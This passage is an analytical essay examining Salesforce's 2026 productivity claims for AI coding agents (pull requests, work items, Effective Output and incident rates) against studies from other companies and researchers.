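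How well an agent handles a migration also depends on how the old code is organized. In the Visual Basic study, Alves and colleagues found that the agent reproduced 92% of the rules and operations in simple features but only 47% in complex ones. It did well when the rules were together in clearly organized files and badly when they were scattered through the code for buttons and forms. Salesforce had a similar problem moving Own Archive, a seven-year-old product from a company it had acquired, into its core system. The files depended on one another so heavily that AI couldn't translate them separately. Salesforce estimated that the job would take two years manually and finished it in four months, a sixfold difference, though it's again unclear whether the two figures use the same units. That is smaller than the 18-fold difference in the API migration, but Own Archive sounds more like the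 old systems most companies have.

Airbnb's experience is closer to the API migration. Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes how the company moved nearly 3,500 test files to a new testing library in 2024. Airbnb had estimated 1.5 years of engineering time and finished in six weeks, which is 13 times faster if one engineer did the work. The first large run converted 75% of the files in four hours. Four days of improving the instructions and rerunning the failures brought this to 97%, and engineers fixed the remaining files by hand in another week. These steps took about two of the six weeks. Building the system presumably took most of the other four, so it matters whether Salesforce's 13 days include writing the rules.

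Google's figures are lower. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers 39 migrations by three developers over twelve months. AI generated 74% of the 595 code changes, but the developers estimated that the total time fell by 50% compared with earlier manual migrations, a twofold speed-up that also rests on their own judgment. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes another Google project, in which AI migrated 5,359 test files in three months. People committed about 87% of the AI's code unchanged, and their reviews were the main bottleneck.

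Bloomberg had the same trouble on a larger scale. Between January and April 2026, its engineers used Claude models to prepare thousands of changes for other teams to review and deploy. In the C++ migration, Corchero and colleagues estimated, without timing anyone, that each task would take two person-days by hand. The agent took 48 seconds on average. The resulting speed-up of about 1,200 times is meaningless as a measure of the migration. By the end of June, at least two months after the last pull request, teams had merged 34.2% of the 2,039 changes and had made no decision on most of the rest.

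A second Bloomberg migration, of Python packages, went worse, and developers merged 10.5% of the changes. Accepting a Python change was riskier for a package's owners because a mistake might appear only when they ran it in production, whereas the C++ changes arrived already compiled and tested. The merge rate understates the value of the work. In 34 of the 51 repositories where developers had rejected a Python change, the owners later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of them reused most of what the AI had written.

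Salesforce's team probably avoided the worst of this, because it was carrying out a migration it wanted, not sending unrequested work to busy colleagues. But "They did it in 13 days" could mean that the team merged the last pull request on day 13, or that customers were already using all 33 new endpoints by then. If the 231 person-days included the rollout and the 13 days didn't, the comparison would favor the agents even before accounting for the number of engineers.

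## What 79% more pull requests measures

The API migration was one project that Salesforce chose to describe, while the 79% increase covers its whole engineering organization. Salesforce divided the number of pull requests its developers merged in April 2026 by the number of developers, then compared the result with the same ratio for April 2025. An average of ten pull requests per developer in April 2025 would have become about 18 in April 2026. Both months had 22 weekdays and included Easter, so the calendar doesn't distort the comparison.

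Salesforce published the same ratio for work items, and in September it gave both ratios for July. Dividing the pull request ratio by the work item ratio shows how the number of pull requests per work item changed, which Salesforce didn't report.

| Change from a year earlier | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per developer | +79% | +88.1% |
| Completed work items per developer | +50.8% | +90.5% |
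| Pull requests per work item (calculated) | +19% | −1% |

The April figure is 1.79 divided by 1.508, or 1.19. Engineers may have cut the same work into smaller pull requests, or the work items may have grown. More pull requests may also have had no work item, because an engineer can hand a small clean-up to an agent without recording it. Timing could also explain the figure, because a work item that needs three pull requests counts only when the whole job is finished. A burst of coding would then raise pull requests first and work items some weeks later, which would fit the July figures, when work items caught up.

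The table's two columns have different starting points, so they don't show that pull requests per work item fell between April and July 2026. If the average work item took 2.0 pull requests in April 2025 and 2.4 in July 2025, both columns would give about 2.37 for 2026. The change would then have been a rise between April and July 2025, when Salesforce's engineers were starting to use their first AI tools.

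### Five pull requests for one feature, or for 33 endpoints

In the invented example of adding a preferred language to customer records, the agents' work went to review as one pull request. The engineer could have submitted five, for the database field, the script that reverses it, the settings page, the emails and the tests. Customers would get the same feature and the team would still complete one work item, but the engineer's pull request count would go up by five instead of one.

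Developers may have a good reason to split a work item into several pull requests, since small changes are easier to review. But even a little splitting can noticeably raise the average number of pull requests per work item. If every item had needed exactly one pull request in April 2025, splitting one item in 20 into five pull requests a year later would raise the average by 20%, about what Salesforce's April figures imply.

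Trivial fixes also count as full pull requests. An engineer working by hand might leave a spelling mistake in an error message because running the tests and finding a reviewer would take more time than the fix was worth. With an agent, the fix takes almost no effort. Anthropic (2025) found that 8.6% of its own staff's Claude Code tasks were small repairs of the kind people usually put off. Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. Such work has some value, but probably less per pull request than work that someone would have done anyway.

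Salesforce hasn't said whether the pull requests from its test-writing agent count toward the 79%.

The pull request count can also understate work, as it did in the API migration. Salesforce estimated that the migration would have taken 231 person-days by hand, but it added only five pull requests to the statistics. The same work would have added 33 if the team had submitted each endpoint separately.

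Even though pull requests vary this much in size, the percentage can still be fair if the mix of large and small changes stays the same from year to year. Agents probably alter that mix, but these cases don't show in which direction. The median number of changed lines per pull request in each April would help a lot, but Salesforce hasn't published it.

### When the count becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. If a manager tells a team to double its pull requests, the engineers can write twice as much useful software. They can also split their changes, choose the easiest work items or fix things that didn't need fixing. Colleagues under the same pressure have a reason to approve quickly. Agents make all this easier, since an engineer can have an agent split a change by adding one sentence to its instructions.

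Salesforce hasn't said that it set a target for pull requests, and its 90-day productivity challenge had no stated measure. The challenge came after the release of Claude Code to all engineers, so it can't have affected the April figure much. It could have affected the July figure more, because teams had by then spent weeks under pressure to show large gains.

The best evidence on how engineers respond to such a target comes from a company that did set one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The engineers used Cursor and then mostly Claude Code, with no token limits. The firm resembles Salesforce in its tools, metric and dates. The study uses records of 196,212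 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The firm reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues looked for signs that engineers had gamed the count and found few:

- The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting would have made it smaller.
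- Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests, so routine chores didn't drive the increase.
- Developers were active about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.
- The order itself went with a rise of only about 10%. Most of the increase came after each developer started using AI, and it kept growing for months.

These checks make it less likely that Salesforce's engineers, who had no announced quota, produced most of the 79% increase by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. They can't show that the extra code was useful, as the researchers acknowledge.

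A merged pull request did come to mean something different at that firm. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Salesforce's rule that a person must review every pull request guards against the first of these declines, as long as engineers still follow it. It doesn't guard against the second, because a busy reviewer can approve a pull request without commenting.

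### From the figure to Claude Code

In the May announcement, Salesforce presented the 79% as a result of rolling out Claude Code and removing token limits. The argument needs four premises:

1. Salesforce counted pull requests and developers in the same way in both Aprils.
2. Changes in staff didn't raise the average.
3. AI, more than other changes at the company, led developers to merge more.
4. Most of AI's contribution came from Claude Code.

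The size of the increase depends on how pull requests and developers are counted. The dashboard that Anthropic supplies with Claude Code divides the pull requests merged in a day by that day's active users, which leaves out anyone who was away. Using data from one company over one period, He and colleagues found a 109% rise when they counted the pull requests that each active developer wrote, and a 131% rise when they counted merged pull requests and included months in which an engineer had none. Salesforce hasn't said who counts as a developer, though it has no obvious reason to have changed the definition between the two Aprils.

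Staff changes can raise the average without anyone working differently. If 100 of a company's 1,000 developers merge nothing because they mostly plan and attend meetings, moving them to another job category raises the average by 11%. Hiring fewer beginners could also raise it, since new engineers take time to learn a codebase. A study by He and colleagues checked for this by following the 246 developers who were active throughout the study. Those developers' output rose 2.3-fold, so turnover didn't explain the increase there. Salesforce could run the same test on its own records.

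It is harder to separate AI from everything else that changed in a year. He and colleagues used the fact that developers started using AI in different months. For someone who started in August 2025, they compared the monthly pull requests before and after August, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a reorganization or a deadline raised everyone's count, the subtraction removes it. Their preferred model, slightly simplified, is:

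log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + 0.11 if the developer uses AI + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

By April 2026, when a typical user had accumulated tens of thousands of AI-written lines, the two AI terms came to 0.38. Because the model uses natural logarithms, AI use was associated with e^0.38, or 1.46, times as many pull requests. That is a 46% increase, compared with a raw increase of 109%. AI may also account for some of the difference, since the subtraction removes benefits that everyone shared, such as automated review. But the 46% estimate could be too high, because productive developers accumulate AI-written lines faster. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, and one of those results was too uncertain to rule out zero.

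On the logarithmic scale, the 46% is about half of that firm's total rise. If AI had the same share at Salesforce, it would account for roughly a third more pull requests per developer, and other changes would account for the rest of the 79%. AI's share at Salesforce could be higher or lower, but the likely age of its code is a reason for caution, since the company has been building software for more than 25 years. Adopting AI raised the pull request count by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no effect.

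### Which AI tool gets the credit

April 2025 was close to the last month before AI tools became standard at Salesforce. Cursor and the in-house CodeGenie became the default coding agents that spring, alongside GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini. In *How Salesforce Engineering Operationalized AI Productivity at Scale*, Wei, Shankar and Nimmagadda reported on 23 June 2025 that six major product divisions had passed 90% adoption within three weeks and stayed above it for six more. Those nine weeks must have begun by about 21 April, so the April-to-April comparison covers nearly the whole spread of AI coding tools through the company.

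Cursor, one of those earlier tools, is credited by its maker with raising "PR velocity" by over 30% among the Salesforce developers who used it. With 75% of engineers using Cursor, that would be about 22.5% across the whole organization. If all of that gain came between the two Aprils, everything else would account for a 46% rise (1.79 divided by 1.225). This estimate is rough, because Cursor doesn't say when it measured the gain or what it compared. If the most enthusiastic programmers adopted Cursor first, its users would have looked faster than their colleagues even without it.

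Dieken gave a similar figure in December 2025, when Claude Code still had a narrow role at Salesforce, saying that AI tools together had increased the code in production by 30%. This may be the same gain that Cursor claims, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

Claude Code could still account for some of the rise before the spring of 2026. Salesforce (2025) was already "deploying Claude Code across its global engineering organization" before the March pilot, according to a joint announcement with Anthropic in October 2025. But the announcement didn't include the number of users, and Dieken's description two months later suggests that most engineers wrote their code with something else.

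The pilot was too small to raise the average much. Its 200 or so engineers were about 1.3% of the total, so even if each had merged four times as many pull requests as before, the company's figure would have risen by only 4%. A large effect in April had to come from thousands of engineers who had used Claude Code as their main tool for a few weeks at most. In He and colleagues' study, developers gained about 12% when they first took up AI, about 50% after three months and nearly 100% after nine. Salesforce's engineers already knew how to work with AI and may have learned faster, but they had also already made the gains that came with their first AI tools.

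The closest independent estimate for tools of this type comes from Microsoft, where tens of thousands of engineers had access to Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, a similar agent from a Microsoft subsidiary, in early 2026. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, estimated that engineers who adopted these tools merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and that the gain lasted through the four months of the study. If every Salesforce engineer had gained 24% from Claude Code by April, other causes would still have to account for a further 44% rise to reach 79%.

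Anthropic reports a figure much closer to Salesforce's. In *Comprendere l'impatto di Claude Code con le metriche di contribuzione*, it says merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% as its staff took up Claude Code. Anthropic repeated the number in December 2025 alongside a survey of 132 employees, who estimated their own productivity gain at 50% on average.

Anthropic's 67% is weak support for Salesforce's 79%. It is also a raw before-and-after comparison, with no stated dates and no control group. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its engineers can change the tool when it hinders their work, while Salesforce's engineers can't. Anthropic acknowledges that pull requests alone are an incomplete measure but considers them a close proxy for shipping features and fixing bugs.

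The choice of unit matters a great deal in Anthropic's newer figures. Amplifying's *Claude Code* (2026) reports from Anthropic's stock market filing that the average engineer's daily volume of code in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 average. That increase probably does not mean 45 times as much useful software.

### What the July figures add

Salesforce's best reply is that pull requests per developer rose 88.1% in the year after July 2025, by which time over 90% of engineers in the major divisions were already using Cursor or another AI tool. The first wave of adoption can't explain that increase, so the cause must be something later, such as better models, heavier use or the move to Claude Code. This is stronger evidence for agents than the April figure, although by September engineers could again choose other tools.

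How much of the rise came after the switch depends on how the number of merged pull requests changed between April and July 2025, which Salesforce hasn't disclosed. If developers merged the same number in both months, July 2026 was 5% above April 2026 (1.881 divided by 1.79). That would be a disappointing gain for the first three months in which everyone had Claude Code without limits. If the first AI tools had already raised July 2025 to 15% above April 2025, the gain would be 21%, which is more in line with Microsoft's experience.

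Salesforce could show whether the count turned upward when Claude Code arrived by publishing monthly figures for the first half of 2026, or by comparing the 44 pilot teams with the rest of the company in March. It gathers the data for both. Until it publishes them, the most reasonable reading is that AI caused much of the increase and that Claude Code probably accounted for less than half of the April figure.

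### From pull requests to finished software

Even if AI did cause a rise in pull requests, customers might not get much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Many colleagues from the same week were using AI privately, so they would have made a poor comparison.

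Developers who had adopted everything from code completion to agents that work unattended made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes, usually smaller than a pull request), but only 30% more releases (versions published for others to use). Agents that run on the developer's own computer, as Claude Code does, increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and what people do next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With that elasticity, and with both given equal weight, the output of one stage is:

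output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Starting from one unit of each, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the same people still have to check it. That ceiling depends on the equal weights, which are only an illustration. Other weights would raise or lower it, but with this elasticity there is always a ceiling. To get past it, a company has to speed up the human work as well, as Salesforce tried to do when it looked for slow approval chains.

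The figures for releases may exaggerate the loss at a company like Salesforce. The study measured activity in public code and doesn't cover software that businesses build for internal use or sell to other businesses. A company that ships on a fixed schedule can put twice as many improvements into each release without releasing more often. However, evidence from app stores is consistent with the GitHub data. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

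Work items are a better test for Salesforce, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has data on resolved issues in Jira, a widely used planning system, which are very similar. The study covers 718 companies through March 2026 and compares those that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents raised pull requests by 23%, but resolved issues showed no significant increase, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Much of the extra code was left waiting for people, because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. These averages are lower than the other estimates partly because they include engineers at each company who didn't use the agents.

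Salesforce's figures don't fit this pattern. Its work items rose by half in April and by slightly more than its pull requests in July, which is what we would expect if the company had removed the obstacles that hold others back. But the numbers would look the same if teams had recorded smaller work items, or had started recording small jobs they used to do without a ticket. Chen and Stratton predicted how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no change in the size of issues. Salesforce has not published a similar check for its work items.

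## Effective Output, the score for the value of code

Effective Output, which Salesforce introduced in May with the words "most importantly", is meant to measure the true value of code and not just its volume. A spelling fix and a migration of 21 endpoints each count as one pull request, but the score should give them very different weights. It rose 151.3% in the year to April 2026 and 200.3% in the year to July, far more than the number of pull requests or work items.

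The score comes from a machine-learning model that analyzes every commit. Salesforce says the model evaluates the code's quality, complexity and effort as a panel of senior engineers would.

### From ten engineers' ratings to a model

The Stanford research group behind the method described it in *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (2024). The group recruited ten Java experts with 11 to 24 years of experience and gave them 70 commits by 18 authors, mostly from companies' private code. It chose these commits to match the spread of sizes across 1.73 million commits from 108 organizations. Each expert worked alone and answered seven questions about each commit, for a total of 4,900 judgments.

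For two of the questions, the experts estimated how many hours they would need just to write the code, and how many to finish the whole job, including debugging and testing. They chose from a scale that ran 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on up to 89. The other questions covered the problem's difficulty, the author's experience, the code's maintainability (how easily someone could change it later) and, in two versions, its structure.

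The model counts the lines that a commit adds, changes or deletes, and the classes and methods (building blocks of a Java program) that it touches. It also measures how complicated the code is and how heavily its parts depend on one another. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learned from the experts' answers how much weight to give each of these features.

| Question | Reliability of the experts' average | Correlation of the model with that average |
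|---|---|---|
| Hours to write the code | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hours to finish the job | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Author's experience | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Maintainability | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Structure, compared with the other commits | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Structure, compared with the best code seen | 0.51 | 0.72 |

The first column of numbers is an intraclass correlation coefficient. It gives the share of the variation in the experts' average ratings that comes from real differences between commits:

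reliability = V / (V + D/k)

V is the variance between commits, D is the variance from disagreement among experts, and k is the number of experts, here ten. Averaging ten opinions cancels out much of the disagreement, so the average is more reliable than any one expert's opinion. With a reliability of 0.82 for ten experts, the formula gives 0.31 for a single one. For maintainability, a single expert's reliability is only 0.10. In Obstbaum and Willoughby's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (2026), the Stanford researcher Simon Obstbaum called the experts' high agreement a big surprise, but it is high only for the panel as a whole.

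The second column is an ordinary correlation, which would be 1 if the model's predictions rose exactly in line with the experts' average. Its square is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is 74% for the hours to finish a job but only 9% for maintainability. The 2024 model therefore estimated human working time fairly well, but predicted poorly whether code would be easy to maintain.

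Even the 74% is probably too high for new code. The group trained the model on nine experts' ratings and tested it on the tenth's, then repeated this for each expert. All 70 commits were therefore in the training data, and the test measured only how well the model predicted another expert's rating of the same code. Testing it on commits left out of training would have been harder. The weak result for maintainability suggests, though, that the model hadn't simply memorized the ratings.

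The group has since improved the model. Yegor Denisov-Blanch, a researcher in the group, reported a correlation above 0.85 in slides from September 2025, *Will AI Replace Software Engineers* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025), but didn't describe the new test.

### What Salesforce has not disclosed

Salesforce hasn't said how its own version works, how much it differs from the 2024 paper or how anyone checked it on Salesforce's code. The paper covered only Java, while Salesforce's teams also write .NET and Python. This limit may no longer apply, since Stanford University's *Software Engineering Productivity Research* lists more than 30 languages and frameworks that the group's model supports.

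The treatment of rework, meaning repairs to recent code, could make a bigger difference. The clearest definition of effective output is in *What Stanford’s study of 100,000 developers reveals about AI’s real impact* (Tenekedjieva Haans, 2025), an article for Proxify, a firm that supplies developers and works with one of the Stanford group's research partners. The article defines effective output as estimated output minus rework, adjusted for quality, and counts any change to code less than three weeks old as rework. If an agent writes a feature worth ten hours and someone merges a four-hour repair to it a week later, the team's output is ten hours with the deduction but 14 without it, because the repair would count as additional output.

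Salesforce doesn't mention rework in its description of the score. In December 2025, it said it was exploring three measures: effective output, low churn (little rewriting of recent code) and highly maintainable code. It has published only the first. Because Salesforce listed churn separately, the effective output score may not deduct for it.

### Where the extra score per pull request comes from

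Since the score grew faster than the number of pull requests, the average score per pull request must have risen. Dividing 2.513 by 1.79 gives the change for April, and the same method works for July and for work items.

| Implied change from a year earlier | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Output per merged pull request | +40% | +60% |
| Effective Output per completed work item | +67% | +58% |

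These figures assume that Effective Output is measured per developer. Salesforce says that pull requests and work items are measured this way, but doesn't say whether the score is. If the score is a company total and the number of developers grew by 5%, the April figure per pull request falls from 40% to 34%.

Larger changes could explain all of it. The median pull request also grew by 74% at the software firm that He and colleagues studied. That growth isn't suspicious, because an engineer with an agent can reasonably finish more of a job before asking for a review.

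The work may also have become harder. Engineers with agents can take on jobs they used to postpone, such as the API migration, and the score measures these better than counting does. If the model's estimate matched Salesforce's 231 person-days, those five pull requests would score as much as ten months of one engineer's work. The score could still undercount very large changes. The experts in the 2024 study could answer at most 89 hours, or about 11 working days, for one commit. Salesforce estimated that the largest pull request in the migration was worth 147 days, so a model trained on the experts' answers might give it only a fraction of that if the team had saved it as a single commit.

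The least favorable possibility is that agents write longer code for the same job. Suppose a shop wants free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more. One agent changes six lines, while another creates a new 150-line class that does the same thing. The experts estimated how long they would need to write the code in front of them, not how long the problem should take, so they would give the 150-line version a higher estimate. A model trained on their estimates would probably give it a higher estimate too.

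### Judging code that nobody spent hours writing

There is some evidence that agents make code more complicated. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed data on open-source projects that had adopted coding agents. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose 53% in those with no shared instructions for AI and 27% in those with files such as CLAUDE.md. Salesforce has many such files, so it should be closer to the second group, although the difference may arise because careful teams are more likely to write instructions. Even a 27% rise matters for this type of score, because complexity is one of the features the 2024 model used to estimate effort.

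When asked whether engineers who avoid AI get worse ratings, Obstbaum said the model evaluates only the code, regardless of who or what wrote it. But its estimates may not be equally accurate for human and agent code, because the experts rated their commits in 2024, before Claude Code existed. When people typed most code themselves, 150 lines were a reasonable sign of effort, since few engineers would write that much if six lines were enough. An agent can write the 150 lines in a minute. Salesforce could check for this bias by having experts rate human and agent solutions to the same work items without knowing which was which.

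Even if the model passes that test and perfectly estimates how long a person would have needed, the estimate becomes a worse guide to value as code gets cheaper. Take a feature that needs 40 hours by hand at $100 an hour. A sensible team builds it only if it expects more than $4,000 of benefit. If an agent cuts the cost to $400, the team can also justify features worth $500. Both kinds of feature score 40 hours. The team gains from building the $500 features, but its score grows much faster than the benefit to customers. The technical workers in METR's survey likewise reported a smaller gain in value than in speed.

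*Ongoing Research on Software Engineering Productivity* (Obstbaum and Denisov-Blanch, 2024) separates output, the work engineers produce, from outcomes, the business results of building the right things. A team can have high output and build the wrong product. The Stanford group doesn't claim to measure business value, and at the time of those slides it was still researching the idea that companies with higher output achieve better outcomes.

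In a later talk, summarized as *How to Quantify AI ROI in Software Engineering*, Denisov-Blanch said that output can stand in for value only when the company directs its extra capacity into useful work and engineering is the bottleneck (Denisov-Blanch, 2025). The company should also watch other measures, including rework and code quality, so that teams don't sacrifice them to raise the score. Salesforce may meet these conditions, but its phrase "true value" goes beyond what the inventors say their method can measure.

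Some of the rise may also come from engineers spending more time on work that the score counts. Obstbaum reported that many engineers with low measured output, especially senior ones, moved to the top after their teams adopted AI. He hypothesizes that they had been reviewing code and helping colleagues, which the score doesn't count, and that AI freed them to write code of their own. In an interview published as Aviator's *AI and Developer Productivity* (2026), Denisov-Blanch discourages companies from using the model to judge individuals because it misses this kind of work.

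### More pull requests, worse code

The best argument for the score is that it can deliver bad news. In one company with several thousand engineers, a group of 350 adopted AI tools in May 2025, and the Stanford researchers compared the four months before with the four months after. Denisov-Blanch gave these results:

- Merged pull requests rose 13.6%.
- Maintainability fell 9%, and the quality of the code became much more erratic.
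- Rework rose to 2.6 times its earlier level.
- Effective output went from 5,726 to 5,791 units, a rise of 1%.

Effective output per pull request fell by about 11% in this case, although it would have looked like a success to anyone counting pull requests. At Salesforce, effective output per pull request rose by 40%. The 11% fall shows that the score doesn't automatically rise when engineers use AI, so Salesforce's increase is somewhat informative, provided its version of the score is similar.

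Rework was a common problem at the time. *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) found that AI appeared to raise output by 30% to 40% across the companies it studied, but the net gain was only 15% to 20% after subtracting repairs to recent code. If Salesforce's 151% gain includes rework, and subtracting that rework also cut the gain in half, about 76% would remain.

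That deduction is probably too harsh for 2026. Obstbaum said that the group no longer saw quality decline or rework increase in teams that give their agents shared instructions and skills, as Salesforce does. He also said complexity was falling in such teams, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues still found the 27% rise in the paper he was previewing. The published figure deserves more trust than a remark in a talk, but both support the view that good instructions limit the damage.

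Salesforce's gain is also far larger than the group's typical results. In July 2025, the median gain was about 10% for 46 teams with AI, compared with 46 similar teams without it. By January 2026, Denisov-Blanch put the median at 10% to 15% and the gains of teams that used AI well at 20% to 30%. Later that year, Obstbaum reported a gap of up to 60% between teams in the upper and lower quartiles, and the lagging teams had not changed meaningfully. That implies a gain of roughly 60% for an upper-quartile team, against 151% for the whole of Salesforce. The comparison is a little unfair because Salesforce measured itself against its own past, so its figure includes every other improvement of the year. Even so, the two main explanations are that Salesforce is doing exceptionally well for a company of its size or that its score is more generous than Stanford's.

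### A competitor's objections

The most detailed criticism of the 2024 paper comes from BlueOptima, which sells a rival measure called Coding Effort. Its *Review of “Predicting Expert Evaluations of Software Code Reviews”* objects that the experts only guessed how long each commit would take. Agreement among ten people doesn't make their guesses accurate, and the paper doesn't compare the guesses with recorded working time. BlueOptima also considers 70 commits far too few to represent professional software, criticizes the restriction to Java, and notes that nobody can reproduce the model without its exact features and weights.

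These are fair points, whatever BlueOptima's interest in making them. Others are weaker. The review criticizes the paper for dividing commits into four levels of automation, but the paper contains no such division. BlueOptima also demands openness from Stanford but explains its own methods only to paying customers and keeps its core calculations secret.

The Stanford group hasn't answered the review point by point, but some of its later statements are relevant to it. Obstbaum said the estimates looked reasonable compared with the hours some companies log for each task. Because there had been so little agreement on maintainability, the group ran separate panels on it, which agreed much more. It has also expanded the training data, which had 4,900 expert evaluations. The summary of Denisov-Blanch's talk now mentions millions.

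If these accounts are right, the objections about Java and the small sample no longer apply to the current model. The objection about accuracy is only partly answered, because the group gave no figures for how closely the estimates matched logged time. Secrecy remains a problem, though the paper offers university researchers access to the model to test its results.

### One engineering organization, several productivity figures

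Salesforce executives have given much lower figures than 151%. On an earnings call on 3 December 2025, chief executive Marc Benioff said AI had made the company's developers 20% more productive over the past year, as Hills reports in *Salesforce Says AI Boosted Developer Productivity 20%, Pausing Engineering Hires*. Benioff has also put the gain at "more than 30%". Two weeks after the call, Dieken said code output had increased by 30%.

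The 20% and 151% figures almost certainly measure different things. If they measured the same thing from about the same starting point, output would have doubled between December and April (2.513 / 1.2 ≈ 2.1), which is hard to believe because Claude Code reached most engineers only in the last weeks of that period.

Benioff didn't define productivity. In economics it usually means output per hour of work, but an executive may also mean how many engineers the company can do without. Dieken's figure measures the amount of code. Effective Output, if it resembles the Stanford model, is mainly an estimate of the hours people would have needed to write the code by hand. A team that ships 12 features a month instead of 10 could more than double that estimate if the new features come with thorough tests and documentation that the old ones lacked. It could then accurately report a gain of 20% in features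 or, say, 150% in estimated hours.

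## What "lower error rates" means

The productivity figures don't measure the problems the new code caused. Salesforce covered those separately in its May announcement, which first gave two error rates and was then revised to give a single total. The Decoder described the result as "reducing error rates", but the number in its article is the total.

"Fewer errors" can mean fewer errors per pull request, fewer total errors, or fewer errors that nobody has found yet. If a team merges 200 pull requests in April and 10 of them cause failures that month, the rate is 5% and the total is 10. If the team finds four more faults from the same pull requests in the summer, April's rate and total won't have included them.

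### A fall of 47% and a fall of 5%

On 12 May, Salesforce reported that customer-facing incidents per merged pull request had fallen 47.1% between April 2025 and April 2026. It also reported that bugs linked to a customer's support case had fallen 46.7% per pull request. By 30 May, Salesforce had removed both figures and written instead that "total incidents dropped by 5%", even with more pull requests.

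It may look as if most of the improvement had vanished, but the two versions agree. Pull requests per developer rose 79%, so if the number of developers held steady:

incidents in April 2026 ÷ incidents in April 2025 = 1.79 × (1 − 0.471) = 0.947

That is a fall of about 5%. The same method works for bugs and work items, with each April 2025 figure set to 100.

| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
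| Merged pull requests | 100 | 179 |
| Customer-facing incidents | 100 | 94.7 |
| Incidents per pull request | 100 | 52.9 |
| Incidents per completed work item | 100 | 62.8 |
| Bugs with customer cases | 100 | 95.4 |
| Bugs per pull request | 100 | 53.3 |

If Salesforce had employed 6% more developers in April 2026, total incidents would have been roughly unchanged. That much growth is unlikely, because the published 5% and 47.1% together imply that the number of developers changed by less than 1%. This inference assumes that both versions count the same incidents, but the wording changed from "customer-facing" to "total", so the second version may include failures that customers never noticed.

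The near-halving comes almost entirely from the larger number of pull requests. If the number of incidents had stayed the same, 79% more pull requests would still have cut the rate by 44.1%. The small drop in incidents accounts for the remaining three percentage points.

A firm can get the same result without improving anything. Say it merges 1,000 pull requests a month and has 20 incidents, a rate of 2%. Its engineers then split every change in two. Customers receive the same code and suffer the same 20 incidents, but the firm merges 2,000 pull requests and can report that its rate has halved to 1%.

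Splitting a release into smaller ones can lower the failure rate while adding incidents. Take a release with two independent faults, each with a 20% chance of causing a failure. If they are released together, the release fails 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²), and the company records one incident even if both faults cause failures. If they are released separately, each release fails 20% of the time, but the average number of incidents rises from 0.36 to 0.40. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation of software delivery, includes this kind of effect and warns managers not to credit AI on the basis of a falling failure rate alone.

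Salesforce didn't explain why it changed the figures, but the total is the better one to publish because nobody can improve it by splitting pull requests.

### What the total says in Salesforce's favor

Salesforce merged far more code, and its incidents did not rise. If every incident came from newly merged code and each pull request was as risky as a year earlier, incidents would have risen by 79%. Incidents per completed work item fell by about 37%. Splitting pull requests can't explain that drop, but smaller work items could.

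The 5% fall is too small to mean much. Salesforce hasn't published the number of incidents, but if it had 100 in April 2025 and they occurred independently, chance could easily move the next count by 10 or 20. Salesforce would need roughly 3,000 incidents a month for a 5% fall to stand out clearly from chance. A 79% rise would be obvious even with 100 incidents. So "incidents didn't rise nearly as fast as pull requests" is a much safer conclusion than "incidents fell".

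Some incidents also have nothing to do with new code. *Salesforce* (2026), Pingoru's log of the company's service disruptions, includes a public notice for October 2026 about a backlog at an outside supplier. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 of 100 incidents in April 2025 came from code changes and 50 from overloads, suppliers and worn-out hardware. If there were 95 incidents a year later, 65 from code and 30 from everything else, code would have caused more incidents than before even though the total fell.

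AI might even have helped hide such a rise. Dieken wrote in December 2025 that AI was helping engineers pinpoint incidents, find likely causes and prepare fixes. A team that repairs faults sooner may fix some before customers notice them. That would be a benefit, but it wouldn't show that agents write safer code. Salesforce could settle the question by publishing how many incidents it traced to a code change.

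### Engineering 360, the source of the counts

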